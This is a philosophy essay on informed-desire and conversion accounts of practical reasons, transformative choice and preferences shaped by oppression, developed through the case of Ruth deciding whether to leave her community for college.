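In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith uses a similar adviser to explain reasons. You have a reason to do something if a fully rational version of you would want you to do it in your actual circumstances. To be fully rational, you must have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones and deliberate correctly. Smith thinks deliberating correctly includes making your desires more coherent. If you want to help one friend, then another, then a stranger, you might come to want to help people in general, because this makes sense of the separate desires. You might also give up desires that don't fit with the rest.

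Smith's boldest claim is that all fully rational people would end up with the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. He thinks this is part of what we mean by a reason. When two people argue about what someone should do, they take themselves to be disagreeing about one question, not just reporting different tastes. Tastes still matter because they are part of the circumstances, so fully rational people could agree that someone who likes beer should order beer and someone who likes wine should order wine. But if fully rational people would not agree even after allowing for such differences, Smith accepts that there are no reasons in his sense.

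It is very uncertain whether they would agree. A person who cares only about his own group could have perfectly coherent desires, and it isn't clear what further reasoning would make him care about anyone else. Julia Markovits has argued that immoral action is necessarily incoherent or inconsistent, which would help Smith with moral cases. In *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?*, Sobel (2016) disputes her argument.

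| Version | What the idealisation adds | Which desires count | What they explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick | Accurate foresight and full imagination of every available course | The person's own, at the time of choice | Her good on the whole |
| Brandt | Repeated, vivid exposure to relevant facts | Those that would survive or arise | Which desires are rational |
| Railton | Complete knowledge, vivid imagination and no mistakes about means | The ideal self's, about what the actual self should want | What is good for her |
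| Smith | True beliefs and coherent desires | Those that all fully rational people would share | Her reasons for action |

### An ideal self who is too different

A labourer with little schooling might love mathematics if he had learned it and felt the joy of proving a difficult theorem. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, uses this case to set out a common objection. The labourer's ideal self may want to spend the evening on a mathematical problem, but this seems to have little to do with what would be good for the labourer. Mark Johnston, whom Noggle quotes, thinks someone can reasonably answer "So what?" on learning what an ideal observer would value.

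Railton shares this worry, so he can't dismiss it. Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* begins with Railton's remark that it would be "intolerably alienated" to think that something could be good for a person without in any way engaging him. Many philosophers agree with the remark but disagree about what it requires.

Asking the ideal self for advice deals with the simplest form of the objection. The mathematician knows that a theorem would mean nothing to the labourer, so he needn't recommend one. But Shemmer asks how the adviser decides what to recommend instead. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, his desire reflects his own goals, not what is good for the neighbour. An ideal self could be just as self-centred. Shemmer imagines a gay man whose fully informed self has tried a relationship with a woman, has come to find homosexuality disgusting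 and wants him to start changing his preferences. Full information doesn't guarantee that the adviser cares about your good. We could require him to be benevolent, but then the theory would rely on the idea of what is good for you, which it was supposed to explain.

Shemmer looks for a version that avoids this problem. It would be strange for the adviser to want the labourer suddenly to have a desire unconnected with anything he knows or cares about. If the adviser imagines that the labourer knows everything too, the labourer becomes the mathematician again. The adviser could instead suppose that the labourer hears the advice, but the labourer would still need a reason to follow it. Shemmer therefore lets the adviser recommend only what it would be rational for the actual person to accept on hearing it.

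This works for Williams's man with the glass of petrol. He doesn't want to die, so he will put the glass down once he has good evidence of what is in it. According to Shemmer, it doesn't work for someone who has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream and whose ideal self has tried vanilla and prefers it. Tasting vanilla has given the ideal self a new preference that doesn't connect with anything the actual person wants. He presumably wants pleasure, but Shemmer thinks that a theory which explains a person's good by that person's desires can't take the idea of pleasure for granted.

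That last point matters less for a theory of rational choice, which doesn't have to define pleasure. Most people want to enjoy what they eat, and this gives them a reason to listen to someone who has tried both flavours. The labourer may also want more interesting evenings. But if the adviser can appeal only to what the labourer already wants, the theory is close to the present-desire account again.

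Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, raises a related problem. David is miserable in a foreign country and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. With full information, he might become a music fan and want his actual self to go. But the actual David may have no feeling for music, in which case it seems wrong to say that going would be good for him. Railton can reply that the adviser must consider David's existing tastes and his ability to acquire new ones. The adviser needn't send David if he would be bored all evening, but if he would start to enjoy himself after an hour, going may be good for him.

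### Why improve the desires at all?

David Enoch asks a more basic question in *Why Idealize?* (2005). If things are good for us because we want them, why should we improve our desires before relying on them? He compares this with fixing a watch. We change the battery because we want the watch to show the correct time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, we would have no such reason to change the battery. Similarly, anyone who improves desires to make them more reliable seems to admit that some things are good or bad whatever we want. Enoch thinks defenders of informed desires start with actual desires and idealise them only to avoid embarrassing results.

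Defenders of informed desires could answer that their theory gives better results, but Enoch replies that many theories could be adjusted to give the right results, so a theory needs something else in its favour. David Lewis offered a different defence: when we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully, and we trust our desires more once we have. Enoch thinks we do this because we assume, perhaps wrongly, that there are values to be discovered. His objection doesn't apply to philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value. Sobel points out that this exempts several of the best-known defenders of informed desires, including Brandt and Railton.

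Sobel's main answer is that we do have something to get right, which is what the option would be like rather than how good it is. To find out which ice cream you like best, a careful tester will vary the order, have you clear your palate between flavours and make sure you are equally hungry each time. She can do this without having any idea which flavour you ought to prefer. Informed desires have more authority because they are for the option as it really is, whereas a desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, for the option as you imagine it.

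Jian's worry about this answer was that the man with the petrol really wants to fetch the glass. Sobel grants that people in his position desire the thing in front of them, and says only that they don't want it as it actually is.

Sobel also denies that actual desires are the natural starting point. Visitors to a town happily ask locals where to eat, though the answer may change what they want. They don't think of the new desire as alien to them. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

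Sobel's answer gives defenders of informed desires a way to decide how far to idealise. They can add facts, experience and vivid imagination, which give a person a truer picture of her options, but they can't change her character just because the new character would make better choices. This distinction is still unclear in some cases, since someone may need a trained ear to hear what is in an opera. Sobel's answer also doesn't help with the alcoholic, who may know exactly what drinking is like and want it anyway.

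### What Ruth would want if she imagined both lives

Facts alone leave Ruth preferring to stay by two points, which a fuller idealisation would have to make up before it could recommend college.

On Sidgwick's version, she would also imagine both lives with the right feelings, such as the pleasure of finally understanding something difficult and the loneliness of her first winter away. This wouldn't necessarily favour college, because vividly imagining leaving home could make staying more attractive. If she could imagine being the graduate who gives studying a 9, she might well change her mind. But it isn't clear that she can do so while keeping the outlook she has at 20, and Connie Rosati and Sobel have doubted whether anyone could hold such different points of view at once.

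Brandt would ask whether Ruth's desire to stay would survive repeated exposure to the facts. Perhaps she learned as a child to associate educated women with unhappiness, and the association would weaken as she kept thinking about the lives such women actually lead. If she had learned it too deeply for reflection to weaken it, Brandt would count her desire as rational. Anita Superson criticises informed-desire tests for approving desires formed under oppression.

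Railton's adviser would know that Ruth could acquire a taste for studying and would be content on either path. Railton allows that the adviser might find the two lives equally good. She would also know that if Ruth stays, Ruth will never have the experiences that might show her what she had missed. But the adviser has to care about something to give advice, and Railton doesn't say whether she would still share the community's view of women. On Smith's version, the adviser would share it only if every fully rational person did, and it would be hard to show that nobody could hold such a view coherently.

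A defender of informed desires who requires only that Ruth know the facts has to tell her to stay. To recommend college, he has to say what else she should imagine or experience, and why that would give her a truer picture of college rather than just make her like it more.

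## The case for reasons that a person sees only after changing

Suppose Ruth imagines both lives as fully as she can and still prefers to stay. On the conversion account, she may nevertheless have a reason to study that she would recognise only if her outlook changed. Williams denied that such reasons exist, because he thought that considering a matter correctly meant deliberating rationally from what one already cares about.

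### Seeing a reason without reasoning to it

John McDowell answered Williams in "Might There Be External Reasons?" (1995). He agrees that someone who comes to believe in an external reason must now be "considering matters aright", or the reason would be no more than a new enthusiasm. But he denies that she must have reasoned her way there. Cadilha (2019), in *An Unrealistic Account of Moral Reasons*, quotes his description of the change as "a transition to deliberating correctly, not one effected by deliberating correctly". Similarly, a short-sighted man who puts on glasses sees a road sign correctly without being argued into it. McDowell thinks something like a conversion could bring a person to see reasons correctly in the same way.

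Usually, though, people learn to see reasons by being brought up well, an idea McDowell takes from Aristotle. In Cadilha's example, you see a passer-by drop a wallet. If you had a decent upbringing, you see at once that you should give it back. A man without that upbringing may know the same facts and see no reason to return it, and no argument that appeals to what he cares about will change his mind. Axel Honneth compares him to a listener who is closed to modern music and can't be argued into enjoying twelve-tone pieces. A conversion would give him as an adult the sensitivity that other people acquired as children. McDowell doesn't say that the man is irrational before then, only that he is missing something.

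Williams also insisted that a reason must be able to explain what someone does. McDowell answers that seeing a situation in the right way is enough to move a person. If you return the wallet, we can say that you wanted to, but this only describes how the situation struck you, not a separate motive. Wang Huaping (2024), in *外在理由与伦理生活* ("External Reasons and Ethical Life"), adds that conversion is a psychological mechanism separate from deliberation, and that after a conversion, a person's new belief about her reasons can motivate her by itself. This would explain how an external reason could lead to action, but it doesn't show that the new belief is true.

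Cadilha objects that McDowell offers no test from outside the convert's own outlook for whether the convert sees correctly. McDowell accepts this. He says that "we have only our own lights to go on" and calls the wish for an external test a fantasy. People can still criticise their convictions, but only by relying on other convictions. Cadilha worries that such reflection will mostly reproduce the tradition a person grew up in, and that seeing the right reasons becomes a matter of luck.

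Ruth's case makes the worry worse, because her elders could accept McDowell's whole account. They would say that they gave Ruth a decent upbringing and that outsiders who urge her to study have never learned to see what matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises McDowell's standard as what a person would want if she were ideally virtuous, and Ruth's elders have their own idea of a virtuous woman.

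### What counts as a conversion

Faulkner (2019), in *The Nature and Rationality of Conversion*, defines conversion without assuming that the convert gets anything right, so it needn't be a change for the better. A conversion in the full sense meets three conditions. First, the person makes a judgement from her new outlook that she could neither see nor reason her way to from her old one. Second, she didn't choose the change. Third, her old outlook no longer makes sense to her from the new one. The first condition is always required, but if only one of the other two holds, Faulkner calls the change a revolution in thinking.

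Faulkner's clearest example is Saul, later the apostle Paul, who was travelling to Damascus to arrest followers of Jesus. According to the Book of Acts, he saw a light from heaven, heard the voice of Jesus and went blind. When he recovered, he began to preach the faith he had been trying to destroy. Nothing he believed before the journey would have led him to preach, he didn't choose what happened to him, and afterwards he no longer had the same concerns. Faulkner thinks Saul had understood what Christians said before he changed, but not how anyone could believe it.

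Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope* describes Plenty Coups, the last great chief of the Crow. For a Crow warrior, courage meant planting a special stick in the ground in battle and refusing to retreat from it, or striking an enemy with the stick before defeating him. After the Crow moved to a reservation, a man could still plant the stick, but it no longer meant anything. Guided by an earlier dream about the chickadee, a bird that learns from others, Plenty Coups came to think of courage as listening and learning what the Crow had to do to keep their land. He allied them with the United States government against the Sioux, their old enemies. A traditional warrior would have been ashamed to pass up a chance to steal Sioux horses, and nobody living on the reservation could bring that shame back.

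The move from Earth-centred to Sun-centred astronomy was only a revolution, on Faulkner's definition. Nobody chose for the old theory to break down, but the new one can explain why the old one worked as well as it did. Having a first child is a revolution for a different reason. People can choose to try for a child, but they may end up with values that their earlier selves wouldn't have understood.

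Faulkner argues that sometimes no reasoning can take a person from one outlook to another, and borrows an example from Michael Lynch. Abel, who has just become a fundamentalist Christian, believes that the Earth is 7,000 years old because the Bible says so. Cain relies on fossils and historical records. They share no further principle that could settle which method to use, and Abel can defend the authority of the Bible only by assuming it. So Cain can't reason his way to Abel's view and would need a conversion. Faulkner uses cases like this against Williams's remark that rational thought shades into conversion without a fixed boundary. Faulkner says that if a change divides someone's life into before and after, she didn't reach it by deliberating. Owen Wingrave might be converted to his family's view of the army even though no deliberation could take him there, and his family might still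 be wrong.

Faulkner also allows that a route sometimes exists but the person can't find it. A conversion can then work like a diagram in mathematics, which makes someone aware of a proof she couldn't follow before. He therefore defines unintelligibility for a particular person at a particular time. Williams could argue that these cases fit his own view, because people can have internal reasons they haven't found.

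Even Saul may be such a case. As a young man, he looked after the coats of the people who stoned the martyr Stephen. Cottingham, in *Conversion, Self-discovery and Moral Change*, conjectures that Saul felt horror and pity, repressed them for years and finally broke down. If so, he already had the pity that later moved him, and his collapse released it. This is speculation about a man who lived two thousand years ago, but when anyone changes, it can be hard to know whether they have acquired a new concern or stopped suppressing an old one.

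### Justifying a change of outlook

Faulkner argues that a convert in the full sense can't justify her new outlook or give reasons for choosing it. She couldn't have justified her new judgements beforehand, because nothing in her old outlook supported them. Looking back, she shares no standard with her former self by which to show that she has improved. Astronomers after Copernicus, by contrast, could justify their new outlook by pointing to what it explained, including the successes of the old theory. The convert also can't give reasons for choosing the change, as a couple who decide to have a child can, because she didn't choose it.

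Converts typically explain their change by saying that they were badly mistaken and describing how they came to see the truth. Saul, looking back, could say that sin had corrupted his thinking. But only someone who already accepts his new outlook has any reason to believe this explanation.

Faulkner thinks slower conversions can have some justification. A revelation like Saul's has a cause, but it is no better a reason for changing one's mind than a blow to the head. Other people convert after a long crisis, when their old way of life has stopped working and they have become aware of another. Plenty Coups could hope that the Crow would revive in some form he couldn't yet understand, which Lear calls radical hope. Such a hope can justify taking part in a new way of life before one believes in it. Pascal similarly advised people who wanted to believe in God but couldn't to take holy water and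 have masses said, because belief might follow. Faulkner compares this to going to sleep, since you can lie down and turn off the light but can't decide to fall asleep.

The convert's hope therefore justifies going to mass but not the resulting faith. Faulkner thinks this lends some support to Williams's charge that talk of external reasons is bluff. *Second Nature, Phronesis, and Ethical Outlooks* gives a more hopeful account of an upheaval described by Lear, in which practical wisdom survives the loss of a whole ethical outlook. If Plenty Coups judged well both before and after the move to the reservation, we have some reason to trust the change, which we couldn't get by comparing the two outlooks. But we would have to recognise good judgement without relying on either the old idea of courage or the new one.

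### Choosing an experience one can't imagine

Ruth can choose whether to go to college, so by Faulkner's definition what would happen to her there is at most a revolution, and she could have practical reasons for choosing it. L. A. Paul argues that such reasons are harder to find than people suppose.

*What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul 2015) begins with Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows every scientific fact about colour but not what it is like to see red, so she can't tell whether seeing it will delight or terrify her, or how strongly. Paul thinks people without children are in the same position when they ask themselves what having a child would be like. Looking after a niece won't tell them, because carrying, bearing and raising one's own child is too different.

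Expected-utility theory requires a value for each outcome. If a couple choose on the basis of what parenthood would be like for them, they can't give it even a rough value. They are like someone asked to assign a utility to winning a lottery without knowing the prize. They might guess the right number, but they would have no good grounds for it. Choosing to remain childless has the same problem, because they can't compare it with something whose value they don't know. Paul concludes that neither choice is rational if people make it on that basis.

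Decision theorists have rules for choosing under ignorance, but these mostly deal with unknown probabilities. Under one rule, maximin, you choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Paul suggests that in a Midwestern restaurant, this might lead you to order the plain steak rather than risk chewy seafood. You can use the rule there because you have eaten steak and seafood before. If you have never tasted Vegemite or anything like it, you don't know how bad the worst outcome would be. Listing "Vegemite tastes disgusting" as a possible outcome doesn't help, because you still don't know how disgusting it could be.

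Parenthood may also change what people want, which makes the choice harder. Bykvist asks whether someone deciding about children should go by her present, career-driven desires or the family-oriented desires she expects to have later. Better information about the experience wouldn't answer that question.

Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, separates several assumptions that Paul's argument depends on. Paul assumes that people should deliberate by consulting their own utilities, that what an outcome would be like matters a great deal to the choice, and that people have to find this out by imagining themselves in it. Critics have attacked each of these assumptions. Some reply that standard decision theory requires only a person's present preferences, so a transformative choice is just a very uncertain one. On this reply, Ruth can use her 3 for studying as a measure of how much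 she wants to study now. Paul's argument is a problem for Ruth if she means the 3 as a forecast of what college would be like.

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that we can estimate the value of an experience we have never had. Villiger reports that several philosophers rely on testimony for such estimates. You can learn that most people with your tastes dislike Vegemite without knowing what it tastes like. Ruth could likewise ask women who left the community for college, though their values would already have changed. Mathony and Messerli's study of many experiments found that people predict their feelings about transformative events no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This casts doubt on whether transformative choices pose a special problem of prediction, although people might be poor at predicting both.

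Paul's own solution, which she suggests in *Transformative Experience* (2014), is that a person can rationally choose to have a child if she wants to discover what it will be like and who she will become, whether or not she turns out to enjoy it. Villiger describes three objections. First, if the unknown quality of an experience can outweigh every other consideration, as Paul says, it could surely outweigh the value of discovery too. Second, it is unclear what kind of value discovery has. If the value lies in how the discovery feels, it can't be known in advance either. If it lies elsewhere, Paul has to explain why it counts for more than other values she sets aside. Third, a wish for discovery doesn't help someone choose between two transformative options, such as having a child and joining a monastery.

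John Campbell objects that people often have better reasons than curiosity about themselves. He imagines someone who takes a job at a high school in a bad part of town. The work may well transform her, but she takes it to help the children. Paul replies that such a person wants to live authentically, and that this can include understanding herself in relation to others. Faulkner thinks this reply misses the point, because the teacher cares about the children and not about her own authenticity. Faulkner seems right, since we would think less of the teacher if she told the children that she had come to find out who she would become.

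Campbell's example shows that a transformative choice can be rational, but it doesn't support the conversion account, since the teacher already cares about the children when she applies. Paul's explorer likewise already wants to discover something. If Ruth went to college so that she could look after sick children at home, she could choose rationally without knowing how college would change her, but her reason would be internal, and Williams could accept it.

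### Moving towards new values a little at a time

Both Faulkner's conversions and Paul's choices have a clear before and after. Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people more often acquire new values by working at it, sometimes for years, a process she calls aspiration. A student who doesn't love symphonies might take a music appreciation course because she suspects there is something in classical music that she can't yet hear. She may have to keep herself awake through the slow movements by promising herself a treat afterwards.

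She can't yet listen for the music's own sake, as a music lover does. If she said she was listening for the treat or a good grade, she would be leaving out the point of the course, and she would know it. Callard calls her reason for listening proleptic, meaning that it anticipates a reason she doesn't fully have yet. Part of it appeals to her as she is now, and part is the value she is trying to learn to appreciate. She regards her present reason as a poor version of a better one and expects to replace it as her understanding grows.

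This makes the change rational while it is under way, because the student can correct herself. She can notice that she has been listening only for the tunes, ask her teacher what she is missing and try again. We don't have to find one moment when she chose to become a music lover and ask whether she had enough information then. Callard's account also differs from Pascal's advice because the student is already trying to grasp what is good about music, while someone could follow Pascal purely out of self-interest.

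Edna Ullmann-Margalit is less optimistic about whether life-changing choices can be rational. In "Big Decisions" (2006), she discusses choices that are hard or impossible to reverse and that change the person who makes them, such as marrying, emigrating or having children. She describes a man who was reluctant to have children because he didn't want to become boring, like his friends who were parents. He eventually had a child, became just as boring and was happy. The choice went well by his new standards, but by his old ones he had become the person he wanted to avoid. Ullmann-Margalit thinks there is no continuous set of preferences by which to assess the decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, her view is that big decisions aren't subject to rationality because they tend to transform people.

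She therefore doesn't try to make the leap itself rational. But she points out that people often avoid leaping and instead drift into a career or a marriage by small steps, without ever facing the decision as a whole. Each step can be reasonable by the desires the person has at the time, and they may be able to go back if it turns out badly. Someone unsure about emigrating might spend a summer abroad first, then a year. The danger is that their desires also shift a little with each step, so they can end up somewhere they would have refused to go at the start, without ever having chosen unreasonably.

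An aspirant has some idea of where she is going, which someone who drifts may lack. But Callard's account applies only to people who have begun to suspect they are missing something. If Ruth has borrowed books in secret and felt there was more in them than she could follow, she can aspire to be educated and has a proleptic reason to study. If college doesn't interest her, she has no such reason yet.

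### Whether Ruth has a reason she can't see

Of the three accounts, only the conversion account allows that Ruth has a reason to study if college does not interest her. Its defenders can hold that there is something valuable in an education, that her upbringing has kept her from seeing it, and that the graduate who rates studying a 9 has learned to see it.

But suppose another young woman, who grew up in a city and enjoyed university, drops out and joins Ruth's community. After ten years, she rates community life 9 and studying 1, and says her eyes have been opened. Defenders of the conversion account need to explain why Ruth would be changing for the better and this woman for the worse, or admit that they can't tell.

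A convert's feeling that she now sees clearly doesn't show that she is right. Cottingham quotes the French philosopher André Comte-Sponville, who lost his Christian faith at about 18 and felt that he had entered the real world at last. Saul was just as sure of the opposite. Cottingham notes that religious converts typically feel that something demands that they change, whereas Comte-Sponville felt liberated. Ruth might well feel liberated at college, and the woman who joined the community might feel that she had answered a demand, but this difference doesn't show which of them is right.

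Ruth's later gladness is no better as a test, because she will be glad at 30 whichever life she chooses. Elizabeth Harman has also argued that expecting to be glad of a choice isn't always a good reason to make it.

Faulkner's discussion of science suggests a better test. Perhaps a new outlook is an improvement if it explains what was right in the old one. After 20 years in the community, Ruth might be able, as a graduate, to say what was good about it, such as the closeness and the sense of being needed, and explain why it taught that women shouldn't study. If she had stayed, she couldn't say nearly as much about college. This test gives some weight to having known both lives. But the woman from the city has known both too, and she may have an equally good account of what she valued about university and why she was wrong to value it so highly.

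A defender of the conversion account therefore has to say what is good about studying that Ruth can't see, perhaps the pleasure of understanding things, or the freedom to support herself and to leave a bad marriage. He then has to defend the value of these things to people who don't already agree. If he can, he no longer needs the graduate's 9 to show that Ruth has a reason to study.

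## Desires formed under oppression as a test of present and informed desires

The present-desire account implies that Ruth should stay in her community, and so does the informed-desire account if it adds only facts to what she knows. Critics think this result discredits both accounts, because the people who kept Ruth from an education also taught her not to want one.

Ruth has an oppression-shaped preference, meaning one a person has because unjust conditions limited her options or taught her to expect less. Superson's term "deformed desire" is narrower, covering only desires that form under oppression and whose satisfaction helps keep the person oppressed. If employers shut a woman out of well-paid work and she comes to love gardening instead, her preference is oppression-shaped, but satisfying it needn't help keep anyone oppressed.

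### How oppression changes what people want

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes, decides they are sour and stops wanting them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Moral Psychology* (2009) explains that people who adapt this way don't control the change and aren't aware of it. Elster distinguishes them from people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can have.

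The fox is an easy case for the informed-desire account, because he has a false belief about the grapes and one taste would correct it. A different fox might know that the grapes are sweet but no longer like sweet things. Critics of the account need cases like his, because tasting the grapes wouldn't bring his desire back.

Nearly everyone adapts to limits, and many of those limits involve no injustice. Pettigrew borrows from David Enoch the example of a teenager who wants above all to be a great composer. She learns that she lacks the talent but could be a very good philosopher, and she comes to prefer philosophy. Pettigrew compares her with a lesbian in Britain in 2012 who prefers to stay unmarried because the law doesn't let her marry the person she loves. Both women have come to prefer what is available to them, but only the second has adapted to an injustice.

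Ruth doesn't quite fit this pattern. Her preference may have formed when college was out of reach, but she now has a place and still doesn't want it.

Hardship can also lower people's idea of what is normal. The economist Amartya Sen cites a survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among the widowers surveyed, 48.5 per cent said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows. Sen didn't think the widows were healthier, since widows in India were often badly deprived. Nearly all the difference came from the answer "indifferent", which 45.6 per cent of the widowers gave and none of the widows did. About 3 per cent of the widowers called themselves ill, close to the 2.5 per cent of widows who did.

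The survey measured what people said about their health, not what they wanted. A widow who depended on her relatives might also have thought it unwise to complain to a visiting official. But Sen later found a similar pattern when he compared Indian states. People in Kerala live longer than people in Bihar and report far more illness, probably because they have more schooling and more contact with doctors. If a woman thinks constant tiredness is normal, she won't want treatment for it. Telling her that it isn't normal might be enough to make her want treatment.

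It is harder to see how information would help someone who has learned to put herself last. Thomas Hill describes such a person, the deferential wife, in "Servility and Self-Respect" (1973). She moves to another city for her husband's career and gives little weight to the friends she leaves behind. She rarely forms interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She doesn't defer in exchange for getting her way about other things. She believes women should serve their families, and she is happy and proud to do so. Hill thinks she misunderstands her own rights. Marilyn Friedman objects that she adopts her husband's wishes without judging them by any principles of her own.

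Superson, in *Feminist Ethics* (2024), adds the example of a student who wants to date her professor because her culture has taught her to look to powerful men for validation. She may feel flattered and get good grades she hasn't earned. But she also reinforces the belief that women aren't serious about intellectual work, which benefits the men who compete with women. Superson thinks deformed desires typically deceive people in this way about who really gains.

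Some writers deny that women's desires are deformed. Christina Hoff Sommers argues that women now have the vote and no longer grow up under undemocratic indoctrination, so we should take their preferences at face value. Some evolutionary psychologists hold that women prefer raising children to competing for status because of how the sexes evolved. Even if this were true of some preferences, it wouldn't explain Ruth's. John Stuart Mill pointed out that there is no need to forbid women to do what their nature prevents. Likewise, Ruth's elders would hardly need to teach girls not to study if girls had no wish to study.

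### The objection to judging by present desires

If a choice is rational when it best serves a person's present desires, the deferential wife chooses rationally every time she gives way, because she most wants to serve her husband and she does it well. Critics find this hard to accept. They add that a defender of present desires seems to have no grounds for objecting to the upbringing that gave her this desire, if she is getting what she wants. Martha Nussbaum makes a similar objection to theories that base well-being on preferences.

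The objection about the wife's upbringing is weaker than it looks. The present-desire account covers which choice is rational for a person with certain desires, not whether anyone had the right to give her those desires. If a robber threatens you, it is rational to hand over your wallet, and saying so doesn't excuse the robber. The comparison isn't perfect, since you would rather not meet a robber, whereas the wife is glad of her marriage. But people can suffer an injustice without minding it. If a town bars women from its library, it wrongs all of them, including those who don't care to read.

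The objection is more serious for someone who uses present desires to judge laws and institutions as well as choices. By that standard, a government could improve its record by persuading people to want less. It might leave the widows of Singur untreated because they weren't asking for a doctor, and spend the money on the widowers. To avoid this, a defender of present desires needs another standard for judging institutions, which her account of rational choice allows.

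She still has to call the wife's choices rational. Hume's followers can accept this, but defenders of informed desires hoped to say something more.

### Superson's argument against informed desires

Superson (2005), in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests*, argues that informed desires don't solve the problem. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. By an informed-desire test, a desire is rational if the person would keep it with full information and without any psychosis or similar disturbance.
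2. Some deformed desires would pass this test.
3. It is not rational to satisfy a deformed desire.
4. So some desires that pass the test are not rational to satisfy.

The opening premise accurately describes Brandt's view, on which a desire passes the test of cognitive psychotherapy if repeated exposure to the facts would not weaken it. It is less accurate about philosophers who set further conditions. Sidgwick required a full imaginative grasp of each possible life, and Smith wanted a person's desires to fit together. Superson's argument works only if some deformed desires pass these stricter tests too.

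According to Suikkanen's (2009) review of *The Moral Skeptic*, Superson holds that even a fully informed and coherent set of desires can be deformed. The deferential wife may learn exactly how much her husband gains from her work and how much she loses by it, and still want to help him at her own expense. The information would change her mind only if she already gave more weight to her own interests. Her desire can therefore survive full information, even though this at first seems to conflict with Superson's claim that deformed desires involve deception, since a fully informed person isn't deceived.

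A defender of informed desires could reply that the wife still lacks a fact, that she matters as much as her husband. If Hill is right that she misunderstands her rights, full information should include the truth about them. But Brandt and Railton want to explain what is good or rational in terms of what informed people would want. If they count equal worth among the facts from the start, they rely on a value that doesn't depend on anyone's desires. They can more safely appeal to ordinary facts, such as how well women do in subjects that their elders call too hard for them. Many preferences formed under oppression depend on false beliefs about such facts. Learning the facts reduces Ruth's preference for staying over studying by more than half.

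Requiring desires to be coherent may not help either. In a study by Kristin Luker that Superson discusses, women took risks with contraception partly because they had absorbed the idea that a respectable woman doesn't plan for sex. Natalie Stoljar argues that such women can pass several tests of autonomous choice. They weighed the costs and benefits, they needn't have deceived themselves, and their beliefs and desires could be consistent. They could even approve of their own desires, because the same norms shaped the approval. Pettigrew describes how this can happen to a gay man in a religious community that condemns his sexuality. He comes to prefer relationships with women, then to prefer being someone with that preference, and so on. His desires are now coherent because he has adapted so thoroughly.

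Some deformed desires would therefore plausibly survive knowledge of the facts, though nobody has shown how many. Invented examples can't settle how many, since Ruth's preference survives because of the numbers chosen for her case.

The claim that it isn't rational to satisfy a deformed desire is harder to establish. According to Suikkanen, Superson gives five marks of deformed desires. They form under injustice, they benefit privileged people instead of the person who has them, they mislead her about whom they benefit, they interfere with her pursuit of her own well-being, and they are inconsistent with respect for her equal worth.

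An unjust origin doesn't make a desire irrational, since a man wrongly imprisoned can learn to love reading there. Nor is it irrational to want other people to benefit even when this greatly harms oneself, as Parfit shows with his example of someone who chooses a painful death to save several others. Full information would remove the deception. Whether the deferential wife is sacrificing her well-being depends on what well-being is, and if it consists in getting what she wants, she seems to have plenty. The argument must therefore rest mostly on the failure to respect her equal worth. Superson seems to recognise this, because she proposes adding a requirement that rational desires be compatible with a person's equal worth.

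A defender of informed desires who rejects that requirement can accept that some deformed desires pass the test. He will say that the wife's desire is rational but her upbringing was unjust, and that people should stop raising girls that way. Superson's argument shows that he has to accept some deformed desires as rational, but not that he contradicts himself by doing so.

### Taking the best deal on offer

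Harriet Baber thinks philosophers are too quick to attribute adapted preferences to people who are badly off. One of Nussbaum's examples from India is Jayamma, who accepts a badly paid job with poor conditions. Nussbaum thinks Jayamma regards this as her lot and doesn't see herself as having rights that anyone could violate. Baber replies that Jayamma has settled for second best, which doesn't mean she likes it, and that she would take a raise at once if someone offered her one.

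Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. Nussbaum thinks Vasanti had come to see abuse as part of a woman's life. According to Baber, Vasanti preferred having a home and basic necessities along with the abuse to having none of them, and she had no option of a home without the abuse.

Vasanti's decision to stay with a violent husband is evidence only that she prefers staying to being destitute, as most people would. It is not evidence that she prefers staying to having a safe home of her own, which would show that she had adapted to the violence itself. Nor is it evidence that she prefers that women in her position never have the option of a safe home. That would be a preference for having only poor options, and a woman could have it while still wanting a safe home for herself if, say, she thought that other wives ought to endure what she had endured.

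Pettigrew makes a similar distinction about the gay man in the religious community. If he chooses a relationship with a woman because he would otherwise have to leave everyone he knows, he is only comparing two packages of relationship and community. His preference is adaptive only if he would choose a woman even if he could stay in the community either way.

Uma Narayan's work on the women of the Sufi Pirzada community, who veil, supports Baber's interpretation. Narayan found that the women complained that the burqa was uncomfortable and made them more likely to hurt themselves. They also worried about their reputations and knew what they would lose if they stopped wearing it. Narayan calls this bargaining with patriarchy, though outsiders often assume that the women have simply absorbed the norms of their culture. Superson thinks the women have both kinds of desire, since they also want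 not to seem sexually available, but they could still be making a sensible bargain.

Baber's reply allows a defender of present desires to explain what is wrong with Vasanti's situation. She wanted something else much more than what she had, and she couldn't get it. Baber adds that even people who have acquired a taste for bad conditions are usually better off when they get what they now like. Their lives go badly because they lack better alternatives.

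How often people are bargaining is an empirical question, as Baber says, so we shouldn't assume either that they are or that they aren't. We have to ask them or see what they do when their options improve, and even that may not be enough. Knowles (2021), in *Beyond Adaptive Preferences*, criticises the assumption that women will move away from subordination and towards flourishing unless something imposed on them prevents it. If that assumption is false, some women might turn down the safe home even though nobody had pressed them into wanting less.

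The bargain also doesn't explain the deferential wife, because Hill stipulates that she isn't deferring in exchange for anything. Baber can reply that few people are like her, and that may well be true, but a general theory of rational choice has to cover those people too.

Ruth could be bargaining. Perhaps she gives staying an 8 because leaving would mean losing her family. If so, she might gladly accept a college place that let her live at home, and we would be wrong to say she doesn't want an education. If she would turn that down too, she isn't just making the best of her options.

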